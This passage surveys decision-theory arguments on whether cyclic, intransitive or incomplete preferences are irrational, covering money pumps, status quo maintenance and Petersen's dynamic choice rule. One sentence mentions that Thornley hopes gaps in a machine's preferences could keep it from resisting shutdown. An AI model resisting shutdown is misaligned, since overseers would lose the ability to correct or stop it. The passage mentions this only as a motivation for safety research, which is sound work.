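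### Cycles that leave something worth choosing

Rabinowicz describes the disputed step more exactly. Let C(S) be the options in a set S that a person considers worthy of choice when S contains everything available. For some sets C(S) may be undefined, which means that the person could not justify any choice. A person strictly prefers y to x if y is the only member of C({x, y}). For Mr. S., with x as the assistant professorship, y as the associate and z as the full,

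C({x, y}) = {y}, C({y, z}) = {z} and C({x, z}) = {x}.

These three facts don't determine C({x, y, z}). Rabinowicz calls a cycle vicious if C is undefined for the set of options in the cycle, and benign otherwise. A premise of the single-choice argument is that every cycle is vicious.

He expects some cycles produced by a majority rule to be benign. Kenneth May found such a cycle in 1954, when he asked 62 students to choose between imaginary marriage partners who differed in intelligence, looks and wealth. Seventeen students chose in a cycle, and in each pair they all favoured the partner who was ahead on two of the three qualities. Such a student, offered all three partners at once, might reasonably consider them equally worthy of choice.

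A benign cycle violates property alpha, because at least one option is worthy of choice from the full set but not from one of the pairs that include it. So someone who already accepts alpha will deny that benign cycles are possible, and the distinction will not change their mind.

Sobel's account, as Rabinowicz describes it, explains how such cycles might arise. Sobel distinguishes between how welcome each option would be given what a person now believes and how welcome it would be on the supposition that one of a particular pair will come about. Only the second kind of preference can form a cycle, because the supposition changes with each pair and may change what the person expects. For example, if Mr. S. supposed that the only posts open were junior ones, he might think less of the department's prospects. Rabinowicz extends this account to larger sets, so that each set has a fixed ranking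 and every cycle is benign. But this explanation doesn't help Mr. S. if he already knows everything relevant about the jobs, since he would then learn nothing new from the supposition.

People whose preferences form a benign cycle can still be exploited through persistent offers, since at each stage they choose between only two results. So someone could accept that every cycle exposes people to exploitation while denying that every cycle makes a one-time choice among three options irrational. Gustafsson had claimed that if the sequential argument is sound, the single-choice argument is too. That doesn't follow if the sequential argument shows only that it is irrational to pay for what one could have kept for free.

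### Does the argument beg the question?

*Disorderly Preferences* (Andreou 2023) defends cyclic preferences and proposes a different interpretation of the money-pump argument. Andreou has objected that the argument begs the question if it assumes that ending up with one option while preferring another is irrational. For every option in a cycle, there is another that the person prefers, so anyone who thinks cyclic preferences can be rational must already believe that choosing such an option can be rational. The series of trades complicates the argument without adding support for the assumption.

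The charge applies even more directly to the single-choice argument, where step 4 is the premise in dispute. Gustafsson could answer that step 4 is plausible in its own right, and that the premises of every valid argument together entail its conclusion. But much of step 4's plausibility comes from cases in which some option is at least as good as all the others. In those cases, someone who takes a less preferred option could have avoided that complaint by taking a different one, which Mr. S. cannot do.

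Andreou needs another way to say which choices are bad. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences*, explains that Andreou adds what she calls "categorial appraisals", which sort options into categories such as "poor", "good" and "great". These are easy to confuse with Levi's "categorical" preferences, which compare two options instead of placing one in a category.

Andreou's main example is Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who receives more money and more pain at each higher setting of a device. He always prefers the higher of two adjacent settings, but he prefers the first setting, which brings no money or pain, to the last, which brings great wealth and agony, so his preferences form a cycle. Some settings are still good and others terrible, although the boundaries are vague and no single step clearly takes him from one category to a lower one. Andreou holds that, barring surprises, a series of choices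 should not leave him in a lower category than he could have reached. He may rationally stop at a good setting even though he prefers the next one.

Categories are too coarse to reflect a small fee, since an assistant professorship at $5,925 is presumably as "good" as one at $6,000. Andreou therefore adds a principle that forbids ending up with an option if another available option is better in one respect and otherwise the same. This principle rules out the assistant professorship at $5,925 when the one at $6,000 is available, but it rules out none of the three original jobs. On this account, being pumped is a mistake because the loss is pointless, not merely because Mr. S. prefers something else.

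Thoma doubts that we need categorial appraisals to reach this result. She argues that preferences alone may be enough if we are willing to judge a whole series of choices. She uses the Uncovered-Choice Rule, which Nicholas Miller introduced in work on tournaments and voting. Option A covers option B if the person prefers A to B and also prefers A to everything they prefer B to. The rule permits any option that no available option covers.

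| Job | Mr. S. prefers it to | Mr. S. prefers to it | Covered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant, $6,000 | Full; assistant at $5,925 | Associate | Nothing |
| Associate, $5,500 | Both assistant posts | Full | Nothing |
| Full, $5,000 | Associate | Both assistant posts | Nothing |
| Assistant, $5,925 | Full | Associate; assistant at $6,000 | Assistant at $6,000 |

The rule permits the three original jobs and excludes the one with the fees. It should also exclude the last setting, which leaves the self-torturer in agony. He prefers a setting with mild pain and a fair amount of money to the last setting, and if he prefers the last setting to some other option, he prefers the mild setting to that option too. An earlier preference-based rule by Thomas Schwartz works less well, because it permits every option in a cycle, including the assistant professorship at $5,925.

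Thoma also objects that categorial appraisals are no more basic than preferences. People usually begin with attitudes to particular features, such as pain and money, and form both preferences and overall appraisals from these. Someone might make a mistake in doing so and prefer the job at $5,925 to the same job at $6,000, or put the lower-paid job in a higher category. In either case, they should still take the extra $75. Thoma concludes that whether a choice is rational ultimately depends on the person's attitudes to particular features.

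Thoma's criticism weakens Andreou's case for categorial appraisals, but not Andreou's case against step 4, because Thoma's rule also allows Mr. S. to take a job when he prefers another. Gustafsson (2022) considers the same rule as a way for someone with cyclic preferences to choose from several options, and notes that it permits all three options in the cycle. He argues that following the rule would not protect a person from exploitation. But anyone who accepts it for a single choice must give up step 4.

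### What a defender of acyclicity must add

A defender of step 3 needs a reason to think that preferences carry over from pairs to larger sets. The best available reason depends on treating preference as judgement. If Mr. S. judges the associate professorship better overall than the assistant professorship, and a third offer changes nothing about either job, he has no evident reason to revise that judgement when the third offer arrives. Someone who treats preference as choice from a pair cannot appeal to this reason, and must defend property alpha or something like it directly.

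Step 4 is harder to defend. With only two jobs, taking the less preferred one goes against the only comparison there is. With three, each job is preferred to one of the others, and the remaining job is preferred to it. The Uncovered-Choice Rule takes both comparisons into account. The defender must explain, without assuming that a rational person always has a best option, why one preference against a job is enough to rule it out when there is also one against every alternative.

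Levy takes Gustafsson's objection to be that cyclic preferences cannot serve their purpose of producing a stable choice. Yet Mr. S.'s preferences do partly guide him, since they exclude the assistant professorship at $5,925 under the Uncovered-Choice Rule. They don't single out one of the other three jobs, but neither would indifference among three jobs. The defender could reply that an indifferent person has no complaint about the job they end up with, whereas Mr. S. would have one whichever job he took. This difference is real, but showing that such a complaint is irrational requires a further argument.

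Step 5 also rules out rational dilemmas, where every choice is irrational even though nothing is wrong with the person's preferences. Someone who believes in such dilemmas could accept steps 1 to 4 and still deny that anything is wrong with Mr. S.'s preferences.

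## Which requirements on preference do exploitation arguments still support?

Mr. S.'s loss seems to matter because he ends up with something worse than he could have had. In this section, an outcome is dominated if the person strictly prefers another outcome that their series of choices made available. In *Incomplete preferences and rational intransitivity of choice*, the economist Mandler (2005) asks what follows if a person's series of choices never ends in a dominated outcome. He separates psychological preferences (judgements about what is better) from choices. He concludes that psychological preferences must be transitive, but that choices may be intransitive if psychological preferences are incomplete.

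### Why the judgements must be transitive

We can reconstruct the argument from three assumptions:

1. A person swaps what they have for anything they strictly prefer to it.
2. If they do not strictly prefer the alternative, they may keep what they have.
3. Offers come one at a time, and the person does not know what will come next.

Suppose someone strictly prefers x to y and y to z, but does not strictly prefer x to z. They start with z and can first swap it for x. Because they don't strictly prefer x to z, they may keep z. They can then swap z for y, which they do because they prefer y to z. They end up with y, although they could have had x, which they prefer. To be sure of avoiding this, they must also strictly prefer x to z.

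Mr. S. can make this mistake without paying any fees. He has the assistant professorship and refuses the full professorship because he prefers the job he has. He then accepts the associate professorship, which he considers worse than the one he just refused.

However, Mandler's requirement is too strong to settle the dispute about Mr. S. His preferences form a cycle, so any series that offers him all three jobs must end in a dominated outcome. Calling that irrational repeats step 4 of the single-choice argument. The argument works better against someone who cannot compare x with z. That person considers nothing better than x, so they could have avoided a dominated outcome by taking x when it was offered.

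The third assumption is essential. If the person had known that y would come next, they would have realised that keeping z meant ending up with y, and they would have taken x.

The argument doesn't rule out intransitive indifference either. The coffee drinker who is indifferent between neighbouring cups, but prefers the first cup to the last, could start with the first and end up with the last by swapping each cup for the next. But if they swap only for cups they strictly prefer, they would never give up the first one.

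### Keeping what one has

Keeping what one has unless the alternative is strictly better is called status quo maintenance. This policy can make a person choose in a cycle even if their preferences are transitive. Suppose Ms. T. follows it and cannot compare an assistant professorship at $6,000 with a full professorship at either $5,000 or $4,900.

| What she has | What she could have instead | What she does |
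|---|---|---|
| Full, $4,900 | Assistant, $6,000 | Keeps the full professorship |
| Assistant, $6,000 | Full, $5,000 | Keeps the assistant professorship |
| Full, $4,900 | Full, $5,000 | Swaps |

If each choice showed a preference, her preferences would form a cycle. In fact, only her last choice shows a categorical preference.

These cyclic choices do not expose her to a loss. If she had the full professorship at $5,000 and swapped freely between jobs she could not compare, she might take the assistant professorship and then the full professorship at $4,900, which would leave her with her original job and $100 less. Status quo maintenance prevents this loss because she refuses the first swap.

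The policy protects anyone with transitive strict preferences from ending up with something worse than what they had or refused earlier. If Ms. T. gave up a job, she made that swap and each later one for a job she preferred, so by transitivity she prefers her present job to the one she gave up. If she refused a job, she did not prefer it to the job she had then. She either still has that job or has one she prefers to it. So she cannot prefer the refused job to her present one, because by transitivity she would then have preferred it to the job she had when she refused it.

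Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, reviews evidence that people do behave this way. Behavioural economists usually assume that a person's preferences change with what they own, in effect treating one person with different possessions as several people. Mandler objects that this makes many claims about preference untestable and leaves no way to judge whether a decision made the person better off. Unchanging but incomplete preferences can explain the same behaviour. On that explanation, Ms. T.'s swap from $4,900 to $5,000 is an improvement, and her two refusals leave her no worse off.

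The policy can still make her miss a gain when one offer depends on another. Suppose Ms. T. is a full professor on $5,000, and the department head will offer a full professorship at $5,100 only to assistant professors. She would have to become an assistant professor first, which she refuses to do, so she misses the $100 raise. Elga's two bets, which guarantee a profit only together, raise the same problem. Someone who follows the policy and cannot compare either bet with not betting will refuse both.

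### Apparent cycles among pains

The philosophers Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels challenge transitivity by arguing that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Handfield (2013) uses incomparability and status quo maintenance to answer them in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*.

Handfield adapts Temkin's main example into a list of twelve bad experiences. The list starts with a month of excruciating torture, continues through illnesses and injuries such as flu, a migraine and a sprained ankle, and ends with many years of a mosquito bite. Each experience is a little less intense than the one before but lasts much longer, so it seems worse. Yet the mosquito bite seems better than the torture.

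Handfield imagines a subject, S, who will usually swap one of these experiences for the slightly more intense but much shorter one before it. But S won't swap the migraine for the flu or the flu for the migraine, even for a small bonus. The same is true at one other point in the list. Handfield suggests that S can't compare the two experiences at either point, so he keeps the one he has.

Two gaps are necessary. If the only gap were between the flu and the migraine, S would still prefer the migraine to the sprained ankle, and so on down to the mosquito bite, then the mosquito bite to the torture, and so on down to the flu. By transitivity, he would prefer the migraine to the flu, and his refusal to swap would be a mistake. A second gap between the torture and the flu breaks this chain of preferences.

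If S could choose freely from all twelve experiences, he would find two to which he preferred nothing, and he would pick one of them arbitrarily. He would never pick the torture. Someone who accepted the whole cycle would prefer some other experience to each of the twelve. Handfield argues that if this person chose only by looking for an option that nothing is better than, they would have no more reason to avoid the torture than any other option.

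That is a good objection to choosing at random from a cycle, but a defender of cyclic preferences could try to exclude the torture with a different rule, such as the Uncovered-Choice Rule. Handfield doesn't claim to prove that S is more rational than someone who follows Temkin. He assumes transitivity when he interprets S's refusals, and argues that accepting a few gaps is less radical than giving up transitivity. He also thinks the easiest judgement to doubt is that every experience on the list is worse than the one before, because it combines many comparisons. His account would not fit someone who remained confident about all of them.

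### A pump against incomparable options

If Ms. T. does not keep what she has, she may lose money because her preferences are incomplete. Suppose she is a full professor earning $5,000. The department head offers her the assistant professorship at $6,000 and then, if she accepts, offers her the full professorship back at $4,900. She has no categorical preference between the options in either swap. If she accepts both offers, she ends up in her original job with $100 less.

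Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump, because only one option appears in a soured version. He also calls it non-forcing, because nothing requires Ms. T. to accept the second swap. She might stop at the assistant professorship, and then the department head would gain nothing.

The pump relies on a gap that survives a small change in one option, as does the small-bonus test for incomplete preferences. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) derives the exact rationality conditions under which arguments of this kind reveal incompleteness. It suggests that these arguments raise a problem for rational choice only if the preferences are complete. Ms. T.'s case shows why. If her preferences were complete, they would have to violate transitivity, as in the small-bonus test. If they are incomplete, there is no violation, and she can choose a job to which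 she prefers no other.

Gustafsson still thinks the pump leads to an argument for completeness. He begins by deriving a requirement of precaution, under which Ms. T. must refuse the first swap.

1. If she knows what offers are coming and makes both swaps, her series of choices is irrational, because she could have kept her original job for free.
2. If a series of choices is irrational but the person's beliefs and preferences are not, at least one of the choices is irrational.
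3. The second choice is not irrational, because she does not prefer the assistant professorship to the full one at $4,900.
4. So the first choice is irrational.
5. Whether her first choice is rational cannot depend on what she goes on to choose.
6. So accepting the first swap is irrational even if she then stops at the assistant professorship.

The first step uses two principles. The Principle of Unexploitability forbids paying for what one could have kept for free, and the Irrationality of Single Sourings extends this to cases in which the person did not start with the original option. The second step is the Principle of Rational Decomposition. The third relies on Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still available. The fifth is the Principle of Future-Choice Independence.

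A person who follows this requirement is safe from the Single-Souring Money Pump, but Gustafsson describes another pump that exploits their caution. Ms. T. is again a full professor earning $5,000. The department head announces a series of four offers, which ends as soon as she accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What she should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Full, $4,950 | Second offer | Accept |
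| Second | Full, $4,900 | Third offer | Either |
| Third | Assistant, $6,000 | Fourth offer | Accept |
| Fourth | Assistant, $5,950 | Full, $5,000 | Either |

We can work backwards. At the fourth offer, she cannot compare her options, so she might choose either. At the third, accepting gives her the assistant professorship at $6,000. Refusing might leave her with the same job at $5,950 and could not lead to anything she prefers to accepting, so she accepts as a precaution. At the second, she is in effect choosing between the full professorship at $4,900 and the assistant professorship at $6,000, so she might choose either. At the first, accepting gives her the full professorship at $4,950. Refusing might leave her with the same job at $4,900 and could not lead to anything she prefers to accepting, so she accepts. She therefore gives up $50 for a job she could have kept by refusing every offer.

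Besides the principles behind precaution, this pump needs backward induction, but only at stages she can reach without making a mistake. It also needs two principles about gaps. The first is Weak Insensitivity to Souring, Gustafsson's stipulation that a gap survives some souring. Under the second, Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity, a gap that survives some souring of one option also survives some souring of the other. He defends this substantial assumption on the grounds that whatever makes two options hard to compare should affect both alike. Ms. T. satisfies it, since a small cut to either salary leaves her title and salary rankings in conflict.

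Finally, the argument assumes that such a series is possible and that preferences are irrational if they force a person to act irrationally in some possible situation. The second assumption is the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability, the seventh step of the original money-pump argument.

For Gustafsson, completeness requires only that people would rank any two options if they compared them, not that they have already ranked every pair. He compares a person to a calculator, which can work out a sum without having stored the answer. Ms. T. has compared the jobs and still has no ranking, so on his view she is irrational.

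### Where Gustafsson's argument is open to doubt

Rabinowicz challenges step 2 of the argument for precaution with an example that closely follows Levi's theory. Ms. T. might accept the assistant professorship because it ranks first by salary, and then the full professorship at $4,900 because it ranks first by title. Each choice is best on one of her permissible rankings. But both rankings put her original job above the one she ends up with, so the series of choices seems irrational, even though neither choice is irrational on its own.

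Gustafsson replies that the example ignores foresight. Rabinowicz then suggests a case in which Ms. T. mistakenly expects to stop after the first swap. Gustafsson answers that if none of her choices were irrational, the irrationality of the series could never guide her away from completing it, because she can act only at particular moments. Levi could agree and conclude that the series is not irrational either. He would then reject step 1, as he does for Mr. S., because Ms. T. did not control her later choice when she made the first one.

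Steps 5 and 6 are also harder to accept if she knows what she will do next. Suppose she knows that she always goes by salary when her rankings conflict. She can then swap her full professorship for the assistant one, confident that she will refuse the full one at $4,900. Gustafsson replies that his argument makes no assumption about what she expects. He attributes the intuition that she needs no precaution to the idea that breaking her own rule would be irrational, an idea that conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability.

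But we can doubt the conclusion without thinking that breaking her rule would be irrational. If she reasonably expects to stop and does stop, she has paid nothing and got a job she cannot rank below her old one. Gustafsson's argument implies that she is irrational because of a second swap she was confident she would not make. A critic could say that making both swaps is irrational only if she had reason to expect the second, and so reject step 1 for people who know their own rules.

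In *Pick the sugar*, Seamus Bradley also defends people with incomplete preferences, arguing that they can still choose rationally over time. He describes someone choosing between a scuba holiday and a safari who cannot compare the two, and considers a series of choices in which three plausible claims conflict. He argues that the connection between what people prefer and what they may rationally choose is subtler than it usually seems.

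### Refusing what is worse than an option already passed up

The philosopher Elliott Thornley rejects Decision-Tree Separability in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He points out that a theorem about people whose preferences satisfy certain axioms doesn't show that anyone's preferences must satisfy them. A money-pump argument is supposed to show this, but it needs substantive assumptions that may be false.

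Thornley proposes that people with incomplete preferences follow a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one they have already turned down. If Ms. T. gives up the full professorship at $5,000 for the assistant professorship, she will refuse the full professorship at $4,900. This doesn't go against her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the job she refuses to the one she has. She also doesn't have to refuse the first swap as a precaution.

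The policy also protects her in the series of four offers. If she refuses the full professorship at $4,950, she will not accept it at $4,900, and if she refuses the assistant professorship at $6,000, she will not accept it at $5,950. So if she refuses the first offer, she can only end up as an assistant professor on $6,000 or a full professor on $5,000. Neither is worse than the full professorship at $4,950, and the second is better, so she no longer has a reason to pay $50.

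Gustafsson would object that the full professorship at $5,000 is a sunk cost once she has given it up, so it should not affect her later choices. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* disagrees, and identifies Decision-Tree Separability as the critical assumption that money pumps still need once a person has foresight. The objection would be decisive if the policy made her act against a preference. But she has to use something other than her preferences to choose between options she cannot compare, and if she may use a coin, it is hard to see why she may not use her memory.

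This shows only that she can rationally avoid the loss. If deviating from the policy is also permissible, someone with incomplete preferences may lose money without making an irrational choice. Gustafsson would call that impossible, because he accepts step 2. But the argument for completeness also depends on a rational person being unable to avoid the loss, and she can avoid it by following Thornley's policy.

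### Petersen's rule

In *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, accepted by *Theory and Decision*, Sami Petersen turns this idea into a general rule and proves that it works. Petersen and Thornley both write about artificial agents, because Thornley hopes that gaps in a machine's preferences could keep it from resisting shutdown, but the rule applies to any chooser.

Petersen builds on Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Bradley's rule, Strong Maximality, first eliminates every option that is worse than another available option. It then eliminates any option that the person considers exactly as good as one already eliminated. Suppose Ms. T. can choose between a full professorship at $5,000, a full professorship at $4,900, and a post in another town. She considers the post in the other town exactly as good as the $4,900 professorship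 but cannot compare it with the $5,000 one. Ordinary maximality allows her to take the post in the other town, but Strong Maximality does not.

Petersen's version, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to plans. At each stage, a person may follow a plan if it meets two conditions:

- Strong Maximality permits it among the plans still available.
- No plan that was permissible at an earlier stage was better than it.

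The second condition only selects among plans that the first permits, so it never requires a person to choose something less preferred. In the Single-Souring Money Pump, it permits Ms. T. to keep her full professorship or to become an assistant professor and stay there, but not to end up with the full professorship at $4,900.

Petersen proves that someone who knows every available plan and follows this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The result holds whether they reconsider their plans at each stage or use backward induction. It extends to plans with uncertain outcomes if the person's preferences between plans remain stable. If they reconsider their plans at each stage, the probability of an event must also not depend on what they plan to do afterwards.

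The proof requires Suzumura consistency, which forbids any loop of weak preferences that contains a strict preference. It doesn't require completeness or even transitivity. Someone who prefers x to y and y to z cannot prefer z to x or be indifferent between them, but may be unable to compare x and z. Richard Bradley shows that Suzumura consistency is necessary and sufficient for Strong Maximality to always leave at least one option.

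### Does the rule complete a person's preferences?

A person who follows such a rule may seem to have complete preferences. Once Ms. T. has given up the full professorship at $5,000, she will always choose the assistant professorship over the full professorship at $4,900. An observer who saw only this choice might conclude that she prefers the assistant professorship. To find out whether she does, the observer would have to offer her the same two jobs without first letting her turn down a better version of either.

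Sometimes the rule requires her to swap between options she cannot compare. Suppose again that only assistant professors can get the full professorship at $5,100, but that she now knows this and follows Petersen's rule. The rule forbids her to plan on staying in her present job at $5,000, because another available plan leads to the same job at $5,100. So she must accept the assistant professorship, and may then either stay in it or take the full professorship at $5,100. Accepting the assistant professorship therefore does not show that she prefers it to her present job.

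John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) that incomplete preferences lead to dominated behaviour. In their example, someone prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. Numerical values can't represent these preferences, because anchovy would need the same value as both pepperoni and mushroom. They call this strong incompleteness. The worry is that someone with such preferences must either miss gains, as Ms. T. would under status quo maintenance, or make choices that effectively complete their preferences.

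Petersen replies by distinguishing the options a person may choose, those they must choose, and the one they actually choose. For example, a hungry and thirsty mule might be unable to compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat, but it could have gone to the water. Similarly, Ms. T.'s second choice is predictable only because she has already made her first. The rule never forced her to choose between the assistant professorship at $6,000 and the full one at $5,000.

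No single complete ranking explains everything she is willing to do. She may take either of those jobs, but by Eliaz and Ok's test she is not indifferent between them, because if an assistant professorship at $6,100 were added, she would no longer take the one at $6,000 but might still take the other job.

The objection is correct about any one series of choices. If her strict preferences are transitive and she knows all the offers, the job she ends up with comes first on some complete ranking that respects those preferences, and someone with that ranking could have made the same choices. But the objection is wrong about her dispositions, because she might have acted on a different ranking. That possibility matters for working out what she prefers, even though it can be ignored when predicting the rest of the series.

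Unforeseen offers cause more difficulty. Suppose Ms. T. chooses the assistant professorship over the full one at $5,000, believing that the matter is closed, and then unexpectedly receives an offer of the full one at $4,900. The rule, extended to take account of what she has passed up, forbids her to accept it. She could have accepted it if this had been the first choice she faced, so her past has reduced her freedom.

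Petersen proves that this process has limits if preferences are transitive. A person remains free to choose between options they cannot compare, as long as no possible option is better than any of them. If assistant professors can earn at most $6,000 and full professors at most $5,000, and the associate post is no longer on offer, Ms. T. will always be free to choose between the two jobs at those salaries.

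Petersen also gives a minimum number of options that remain open in this way, but only for people whose options fall into separate classes, where each option is comparable to every other option in its class and to none outside it. Ms. T.'s jobs don't fall into such classes, because she can't compare an assistant professorship at $6,000 with a full professorship at $5,000, but both are better than an assistant professorship at $4,500.

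### Unforeseen offers and transitivity

Knowing the offers in advance matters even more for transitivity. Suppose someone prefers x to y and y to z, but cannot compare x with z. They choose z over x, then pay a cent to swap z for y, and another to swap y for x. They have now paid two cents for x, which they could have chosen for free at the start.

In discussion of his essay, Thornley replied that foresight protects this person, who would know that z leads to x minus two cents and so would take x at once. He thinks there are probably no money pumps for transitivity either, although he cares more about defending incomplete preferences. But he conceded that the assumption that a person knows every trade in advance may be doubtful.

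Without that assumption, Thornley's policy can conflict with the person's preferences. After they turn down x, the policy forbids them to accept y, because y is worse than x. But they have z and prefer y to it, so they must either break the policy or refuse an option they prefer.

This conflict cannot arise if strict preferences are transitive. Suppose Ms. T. turned down one job for another that she did not consider worse. If she now prefers a new offer to her current job, the new offer cannot be worse than the job she turned down, because then her current job would also be worse than the one she turned down. Petersen similarly adds transitivity as a requirement when people may discover new options along the way. The case for transitive strict preferences is therefore strongest for people who don't know what they will be offered later, as most people usually don't.

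Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that the classic pump covers only cycles of strict preference, and discusses an argument by Gustafsson that extends it to other failures of transitivity. Suppose a drinker prefers coffee with three lumps of sugar to coffee with one, but is indifferent between one lump and two, and between two and three. We can offer the drinker three gambles that depend on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn.

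| Gamble | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Three lumps | One lump | Two lumps |
| Second | One lump | Two lumps | Three lumps |
| Third | Two lumps | Three lumps | One lump |

The first gamble gives a better cup than the second if the ball is red and an equally good cup otherwise. The second is better than the third if the ball is green and equally good otherwise, and the third is better than the first if the ball is blue and equally good otherwise. If a person must prefer a gamble that is sometimes better and never worse, the drinker's preferences form a cycle. Gustafsson can then use the money pump for cyclic preferences, but his argument then depends on all of that money pump's assumptions.

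The argument works only if the drinker is indifferent wherever they have no strict preference. If they could not compare two lumps with one or three, no gamble would be at least as good as another for every colour, and no cycle would follow. Gustafsson rules this out by appealing to completeness, so his full case for transitivity also depends on the principles behind the argument for completeness, including Decision-Tree Separability.

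The table applies these results to both kinds of preference. Levi defines categorical preferences as acyclic and transitive, so the middle column also shows what support the arguments give these requirements if one rejects that definition.

| Requirement | For categorical preference | For pairwise choice |
|---|---|---|
| Acyclicity | True by definition for Levi. Against someone who rejects the definition, persistent offers show that cycles can be costly, but showing that they are irrational takes a further principle, such as Gustafsson's principle about plans. | Not required. A person with incomplete preferences can choose in a cycle without loss by keeping what they have. Someone who swaps whenever a majority of their rankings favours it can lose. |
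| Transitivity | True by definition for Levi. For others, unforeseen offers give good support to transitive strict preference. If people know every offer, Suzumura consistency is enough to avoid loss. Transitive indifference needs a principle about gambles as well as the pump for cycles. | Not required if preferences are incomplete and the person keeps what they have, or remembers what they have passed up. |
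| Completeness | Not supported unless we accept Decision-Tree Separability and Gustafsson's other principles. A person can avoid loss by refusing anything worse than an option they have passed up. | A person who must take one of two options will take one, so no argument from exploitation is needed. This does not fill any gap in their categorical preferences. |
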